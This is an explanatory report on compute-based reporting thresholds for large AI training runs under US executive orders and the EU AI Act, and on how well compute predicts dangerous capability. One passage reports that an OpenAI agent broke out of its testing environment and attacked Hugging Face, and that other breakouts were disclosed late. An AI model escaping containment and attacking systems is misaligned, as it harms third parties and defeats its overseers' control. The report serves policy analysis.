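# Reporting thresholds for large AI training runs and how US federal agencies assess the results

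## What reporting thresholds are and how they came about

A reporting threshold for artificial intelligence is a limit that a government sets to identify the most powerful models. A company whose model exceeds it must tell officials what it is building. The Biden administration set such a threshold for the United States in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), based mainly on the amount of computation used to train a model. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and in June 2026 he set up a voluntary review of new models. As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires a company to report that it is training a large model.

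### Training runs, and why nobody fully knows the result in advance

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model produces in response to an input. The numbers start out roughly random. Computers then work through a huge body of data, much of it text, and at each step they compare the model's prediction with the data and adjust the numbers so that the next prediction is slightly closer. Engineers call this self-supervision, because the right answers are already in the data and nobody has to label them by hand. The whole computation is called a training run, and for the largest models it takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by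 26 zeros.

The developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the amount of compute, and can forecast fairly well how closely the finished model will predict text. It is much harder to forecast which specific things the model will be able to do. For example, any skill at finding security holes develops as the model learns to predict computer code, without an engineer programming it in. Nobody can detect that skill by reading the model's billions of parameters, so someone has to test the model.

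A red-team test is a structured attempt to find out what harm a model can do or be made to do. Testers act as attackers and look for dangerous abilities, ways around the safeguards and behaviour the developer did not expect. These tests can miss problems. A model that fails at a task under one set of instructions may succeed with better instructions, extra software tools or a little more training, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than one that does.

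### Why a government might want notice

A government that hears about a model when the public does has no time to prepare for it. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic announced that it would first give Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find software flaws worried security experts, to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic chose to give them this head start, and a reporting duty takes part of that choice away from the company. Release can also be hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and skilled users can often remove the safeguards.

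In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) strongly criticizes the current US arrangement but accepts its premise that governments have for decades reviewed dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, before release. She adds that US export-control rules have long included public numerical limits, such as the bit length of an encryption key. Companies could use these limits to work out their obligations, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. A threshold counted in operations is the same kind of limit.

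Notifying officials only when a model is released may also be too late. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other firms later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A report on a planned training run would not have prevented these breakouts, but officials would have received it before the model existed.

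Trump called the 2023 reporting duty overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to CIO Dive. The burden depends on where the threshold is set and what the report must contain, and paperwork alone is unlikely to slow the industry if the duty covers only a handful of very rich companies. Concerns about security are harder to answer, because a useful report has to contain some of the details a thief would want. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a warning, made about the voluntary review of 2026, that sensitive model details collected in federal systems could attract attackers.

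### The five steps from threshold to decision

Between a training run and a government decision lie five steps, and a scheme can fail at any of them.

1. A developer crosses a threshold. This may be a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, or a capability threshold, a level of measured ability above which a duty or safeguard applies. A developer can work out the compute before the run begins. To measure ability, it needs a model that is at least partly trained.
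2. The developer files a report, which may cover the planned run, the security around it and the results of red-team tests.
3. An agency receives the report. It needs legal authority to demand one and staff who can understand it.
4. Specialists assess the risk. Much of their work concerns uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had.
5. The government acts or does not. It can warn the operators of critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, finance and hospitals whose failure would seriously harm the country), ask the developer for stronger safeguards or, if it has the legal power, delay the release.

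An imaginary company, Tarn, plans to train a general-purpose model under the 2023 order with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the order's main threshold. On a cluster of chips that sustains 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second, the run will last about three months. Tarn has to tell the Commerce Department about the plan and describe how it protects the training process from spies and hackers. Once the weights exist, it must also report who owns and holds them and how it guards them. Its red team then tests the model for some weeks and finds that about one time in five it can write a working program for breaking into a common type of server software, a rate nobody at Tarn had predicted. Tarn trains the model to refuse such requests, tests it again and reports the results and the fix. Government specialists then have to judge whether the model would help a criminal gang a great deal or whether the gang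 could do as well with tools it already has. If they conclude that the gain is large, officials can alert the makers of the server software and press Tarn to delay the release. Tarn may well agree, but if it refuses, the order's reporting provisions give officials no power to stop the release.

### The order of October 2023

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". He based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence.

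The Biden administration defined a dual-use foundation model by several conditions, all of which a model had to meet. Its developer has trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it shows high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order lists three examples of such tasks:

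- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- powerful cyber attacks, through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight by deception or concealment.

Safeguards do not take a model outside the definition. If it can help with a nerve agent but normally refuses, it still counts.

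The last condition is difficult to apply because a company cannot be sure what a model can do until training is over. The order therefore used the amount of computation as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The amount of computation does not by itself measure whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, so the test results in the reports were supposed to show whether there was any danger.

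It is unclear how much the reports would have shown. The order left it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body within the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance existed, a company had to hand over the results of any tests it had already run on certain subjects: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so those that tested more would have had more to report.

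The order uses "training run" narrowly, for cases in which a foreign customer rents American cloud computing to train a large model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. This can mislead readers, because the term ordinarily covers any model and any developer.

### Proposal, rescission and return

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would require regular reports. The rule was still a proposal when the presidency changed hands.

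The Trump administration then revoked 78 Biden-era executive actions on 20 January in *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The order lists Executive Order 14110 among them but gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under the old orders. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review those agency actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

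Executive Order 14148 ended the reporting duty by revoking Biden's order, though some papers wrongly credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains a letter of 17 March 2025 in which Trump informs the Speaker of the House that Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order. He reported this to Congress under the laws on national emergencies because Biden had used the same order to amend an older emergency declaration on foreign cyber attacks, which remained in effect.

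Some testing continued through agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. But the White House showed little interest in a larger role until Mythos appeared and, according to CIO Dive, upended its thinking. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. Nothing in its section on model review authorises a compulsory licence. The threshold was now based on capability instead of compute, and crossing it no longer created an obligation for developers.

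### What is in force in December 2026

That voluntary review is still the federal system. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that it should become mandatory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the framework for the review in August and kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. In mid-October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

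"Voluntary" may be too mild a word for this arrangement. Conner's title calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and De Mooy points to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in the summer, which the government caused with an export-control order. In October the President's AI task force warned developers that they had to report security incidents or face unspecified consequences. By 12 November, officials on the task force were recommending limits on legal liability to encourage such reports, according to *American Recommendation to AI Companies on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, an Arabic account from Shorouk News that relays Bloomberg. Such pressure can matter a great deal to a company, but it falls short of a reporting threshold because incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and no published criterion establishes in advance when a developer has to come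 forward.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. The FRONTIER Act, in the version summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author was still reworking it in November and that her Republican partner had not signed on to the changes.

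Pressure for a federal law has grown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that require risk assessments and let the government halt the development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But a Republican still holds the White House, and Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. For now, the states impose firmer duties. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

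## Thresholds counted in computing operations

A company can usually tell in advance whether a training run will exceed a compute threshold, because it has already decided how many chips to book and how much data to use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), written to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, describe two ways to calculate the amount of compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model.

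### Two ways to calculate training compute

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

The peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the chips achieve. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and one another. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, a single A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

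The Commission gives a more realistic example, in which a developer trained a language model with a billion parameters using 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, a later Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half their peak, the training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The second method ignores the chips and uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

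training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce a prediction, the computer performs two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations. The proposed reporting rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without this convention, a company could have halved its total by counting each pair as one.

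Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good check because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI models, lists the same figure. This total is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

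The shortcut works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula needs the number used per token. For example, a model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens requires about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 600 billion gives 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times too high and wrongly puts the model above the European threshold. The formula also leaves out the computation that compares each token with the others in the same passage. The Commission treats that as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once, which is true of any large model today.

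### The 2023 order's figures in chips and days

Executive Order 14110 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations and also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At its maximum speed, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real clusters don't reach their maximum, and at 35% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a large run, the same work would take about 33 days. The cluster threshold is therefore roughly the size at which a company could finish a reportable training run in a month.

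The number of chips needed for such a cluster depends on the precision of the arithmetic, meaning the number of bits used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the calculation faster but less exact. Developers long trained mostly with 16-bit numbers but have been moving some of the work to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Nvidia also advertises speeds "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the nominal speed again by skipping some multiplications by zero but seldom helps in training.

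| Chip and arithmetic | Peak operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10^14 | about 321,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 51,000 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 |

The order referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the precision, so the same H100 cluster could be at a quarter of the threshold or just over it, depending on the precision used. BIS resolved part of this ambiguity in its proposed rule by measuring capacity without sparsity, which removes the last row of the table. It did not choose among the other rows, though the words "theoretical maximum" suggest the fastest arithmetic that a company could use for training.

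Whether a company has to report its cluster can depend on the precision at which the peak speed is measured. Suppose the imaginary company Tarn has a cluster that sustains 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second, and that this is 35% of its peak. The peak is then about 7 × 10^19, which takes around 72,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Tarn has to report its training run, which is twice the threshold size, but its cluster is below the threshold for clusters. Measured at 8-bit precision, the same chips have a peak of 1.4 × 10^20, and Tarn has to report the cluster as well.

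Precision causes less trouble for the training total, because the Commission tells companies to count all operations equally, however many bits they involve. But a company using the hardware method will report half the true figure if it trains in 8-bit arithmetic, measures its utilisation against the 8-bit peak and then multiplies by the 16-bit peak.

### The lower line for biological models

The Biden administration set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which are strings of letters representing DNA, RNA or proteins. A model can learn patterns in these sequences much as a language model learns from text, and then predict how a protein folds or propose a new one.

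The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one because these models are much smaller. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none that had been publicly disclosed. A single threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered none of the publicly disclosed biology models. The administration did not explain in the order why it chose a factor of a thousand rather than a hundred.

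A few models passed 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler knew of one by July 2024, probably xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^23 operations by the formula above. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported about 10^24 operations for the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024, while the order was in force. The Arc Institute and its partners presented Evo 2, a DNA model, in February 2025, when the order was no longer in force. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on more than nine trillion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^24 operations.

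There are good reasons to doubt that a compute threshold suits this field. Heim and Koessler, who are unsure themselves, point out that researchers have much less evidence for biology than for language about how ability grows with compute, and that data quality matters more for specialised tools. They also worry about how many people the threshold would cover. A thousand H100s at 35% utilisation reach 10^23 operations in a little over three days, which is within reach of many universities and small companies. The order also left a gap by not defining "primarily". A general-purpose model trained on a large amount of biological data, among much else, would have been subject to the 10^26 threshold.

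The regulatory text BIS proposed in 2024 includes the threshold of 10^26 operations but not the lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. In the accompanying notes, BIS said it would deal with biological models above 10^23 in "a separate survey", so the lower threshold would not have been part of the permanent quarterly reporting system.

### The European presumption and the two-week notice

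The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The American order set a much higher threshold and imposed only reporting duties on developers who crossed it.

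A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Developers allocate their chips before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 operations. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its compute during training and afterwards. The notification need only give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it.

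The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which is generous for a rule with a fixed cutoff. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may actually be above the cutoff, at 1.17 × 10^25, and it would have followed the guidance without notifying anyone.

The threshold creates a presumption that a company can contest, but the company bears the burden of proving that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or, in exceptional cases, poses no systemic risk. As under the American definition, safeguards do not help its case. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

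The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines also use 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, for models that generate language or that produce images or video from text. The US threshold for biology is also 10^23, but the two are unrelated.

### What goes into the total

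The formulas cover a single training run, but developers build a modern model in several stages. They pre-train it on a huge dataset, fine-tune it on smaller, more selective ones, and often use other models to generate some of the training data. A company near a threshold can be above or below it depending on which stages it counts.

The AI Act counts compute cumulatively, and the Commission's general rule is that a company should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that are not publicly accessible. Discarded samples also count, so if a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. A company that merges the weights of several models into one has to add up the compute used to build each one.

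Companies may leave out failed experiments whose results they discard, as well as exploratory research that only informs their engineers. Discarded samples still count if they were part of producing data that the developer used. Companies may also leave out safety tests, which is sensible because counting them would discourage testing.

The exemption for distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model. This has a practical reason, since the smaller model's developer may not know how much compute that was. But a capable model may then have a low compute count.

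Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. In the cases they examined, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% apart from one small robotics model, so including it would rarely change the result. They also thought it impractical to remeasure compute after every fine-tuning. Their figures predate the release of reasoning models, which go through long reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after pre-training. For those models, counting only pre-training could leave out a substantial part of the total, so the Commission's broader count looks safer.

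Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than most companies will use to adapt a model.

The American texts contain far less detail. Biden's order referred only to the computing power used to train a model. In 2024, BIS defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. It didn't explain how to treat synthetic data or merged models, or whether a company should add up successive runs on the same model. Its rule would have applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, so a company that trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then used another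 4 × 10^25 on a separate round of reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run was large enough to report.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It lists another 22 that it believes took fewer but cannot rule out. The newest entries are from mid-2025, so the true number in December 2026 must be higher.

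These are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. Where a developer has published too little to apply either formula, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. The true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. A large part of the case for mandatory reports is that they give governments the developer's own numbers, so governments do not have to rely on such estimates.

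Only two models on Epoch's list have an estimate above 10^26 operations. Epoch puts Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls that estimate speculative and thinks the real figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch gives no estimate for some of the strongest models of that period, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so other models may also have exceeded 10^26.

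Forecasts suggest that the number of models above these thresholds will grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, chip performance and the number of new models. Its middle scenario has about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, and rises to 528 if that spending climbs to $1 trillion and more companies compete. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

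An agency might have to deal with more models than Epoch counts. Epoch treats a base model and everything its developer builds on top of it as one, so the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 appear as a single model. It also includes only notable models, which has little effect on the count near the frontier but a large effect at lower compute thresholds. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations, and fewer than half of them met its criteria for notability.

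The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models because the same few developers release one model after another. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. If 15 companies each trained two large models a year, BIS would have 30 sets of test results to read. A small expert office could manage that, but it could handle a few hundred only by skimming most of them.

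### Why the lines are where they are, and how they move

Heim and Koessler explain the difference between the two thresholds by how much compute the largest existing models had used. Legislators could see this in 2023, but they had little evidence about how well compute predicts danger, which is disputed. Neither threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous.

The US threshold was higher than the computing used to train the leading models of the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch's estimate, or a fifth of the threshold. In 2024 BIS still thought that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A threshold at that level exempts existing models and covers the next generation, whose abilities are still unknown. That is a reasonable starting point for a system meant to give early warning.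 California and New York later used the same figure in their laws.

The EU threshold covered GPT-4 and a handful of similar models from the beginning, which fits the AI Act's reference to the most advanced models. The EU also attached heavier duties to its threshold, and testing and security rules that applied to no model on the market would have made little sense.

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, with better instructions, software tools or fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler report estimates that such changes can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They suggest that a regulator could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower than it otherwise would. On that view, a threshold of 10^26 operations makes sense only if the regulator believes that even today's best models with every such improvement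 added are not yet worrying.

A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year, or tenfold in less than two years. Grok-3, released 16 months after Biden signed the order, used more than four times the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The order had been revoked a month before the release. No publicly known model crossed the threshold while the reporting duty was in force, although xAI was probably training Grok-3 in the order's last months and would have had to report the work in progress.

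Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold is less obvious. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies with less money for compliance, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Both are reasons to raise it. The right choice also depends on how many people want to misuse such models and how well society can defend itself, and an agency can't determine either from data on training runs.

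Biden's order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis", in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. BIS expected later updates to limit the number of companies that had to report, which suggests that it expected to raise the threshold. But its proposed rule would have slowed such changes because it put the 10^26 figure in the regulation itself. BIS would have had to amend the regulation each time it changed the figure, ordinarily after inviting public comment.

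The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. It can also add other tests, such as benchmark scores. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

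The Commission says that the standard for "high-impact capabilities" will rise as the most advanced models improve, but during the delay, the threshold for presuming that a model has them stays at 10^25 operations. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations today has to notify the Commission, even though it has a reasonable argument that the model is far from the most advanced. The Commission has said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold when it assesses such arguments. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, it may spend a lot of time granting individual exceptions.

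A threshold that rose with the size of the largest training run would avoid this. Historically, about three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch projects 11 in 2030 in its middle scenario, which would mean far fewer reports than a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. But a company planning a run does not know how large its rivals' runs are, so it could not tell whether it had to report. An agency that received reports from all the companies would know, and could publish a new fixed threshold each year.

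## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

The case for the American and European thresholds depends on the claim that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler break this claim into three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models tend to pose more risk, because people can do more harm by misusing them and will rely on them for more important tasks.

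The link between training compute and loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, is the best established of the three. Researchers have measured it across many models and call the resulting curves scaling laws. The link between loss and particular skills is less regular, because a skill can seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. The link between skills and harm depends heavily on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm and how good the defences are. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

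### The case for a first filter

They still defend it, mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the compute before a run starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Compute is also hard to fake. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting the compute and changing nothing else produces a weaker model. A high threshold also leaves out universities and most start-ups, because at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and those for 10^25 about $7 million.

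Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap to comply with and easy to reverse. They argue that a company that crosses the threshold should notify the government and test its model, and that the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. The EU's Digital Services Act works in a similar way. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make the platform harmful.

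### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to set a fixed compute threshold. She headed the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models. Her best-known evidence is a series of cases in which a model's size did not predict its performance. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

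These comparisons are a little unfair to compute thresholds because they count parameters, not training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The smaller model still performed better with less compute, so the example is evidence against compute as a proxy for capability, but weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest.

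Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Researchers have confirmed scaling laws for loss, but a regulator wants to know when a model will be able to help with a weapon or a cyber attack. Performance at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have developed erratically. The curves are often based on fewer than 100 models. A regulator who sets a threshold for future models has to extrapolate well beyond that data, where such forecasts are weakest.

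Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the threshold's purpose, which is only to filter which models get examined. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, because the examination can clear them, but it does not help with dangerous models below it, because nobody examines them. The dispute therefore depends on how often a model with a new and dangerous ability will fall below the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argues that this should be rare because the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Developments since then have weakened that argument.

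### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods, cleaner data and better model designs, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, and found rates of improvement higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

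Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach a worrying level of hacking skill, and this requirement falls threefold each year. It would be 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The two-year figure is barely above the European threshold and about a ninth of the American one. If the requirement instead halved every five months, the fast end of the 2024 range, it would be 3.6 × 10^24 after two years, which is below both thresholds.

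| Time for the requirement to halve | Reduction per year | Needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | almost 4 years |
| 7.6 months | threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | about 17 months |

The cost falls even faster than the compute, because chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At the threefold rate, an ability that first took a $70 million training run takes one costing about $4 million two years later. By then, developers can train a model with the ability that worried the regulator while staying below the threshold, and many more companies can afford to do so.

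A fixed threshold therefore becomes more permissive each year. At the threefold rate, a run just below 10^26 operations in October 2026 can match the performance that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. But these rates describe performance on general tests, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for dangerous skills falls equally fast. Heim and Koessler regard the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a regulator should lower the threshold, because society may get better at defending itself in the meantime.

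One response is to regulate "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods. A developer might report that its model is as good as GPT-4 would have been if trained with four times the compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now because researchers have not agreed on which test to use for the comparison, and checking a company's figure could require access to its trade secrets.

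### GPT-5 and the move to reasoning

Efficiency gains of this kind are gradual, and Heim and Koessler did not expect an abrupt break in the link between compute and risk. But around September 2024, developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the extra reinforcement learning behind these models lets a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. This estimate is rough, is based on limited data, and varies from test to test. At the threefold annual rate, a tenfold saving equals about two years of ordinary progress.

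Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best models improve by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5. The scale reduces many skills to one number and does not measure danger, but a regulator who ranked these three models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it scores lowest.

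Compute and ability are still related when the method stays the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which he says used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performs at least as well as the curve predicts. OpenAI then found a cheaper way to improve on GPT-4.5.

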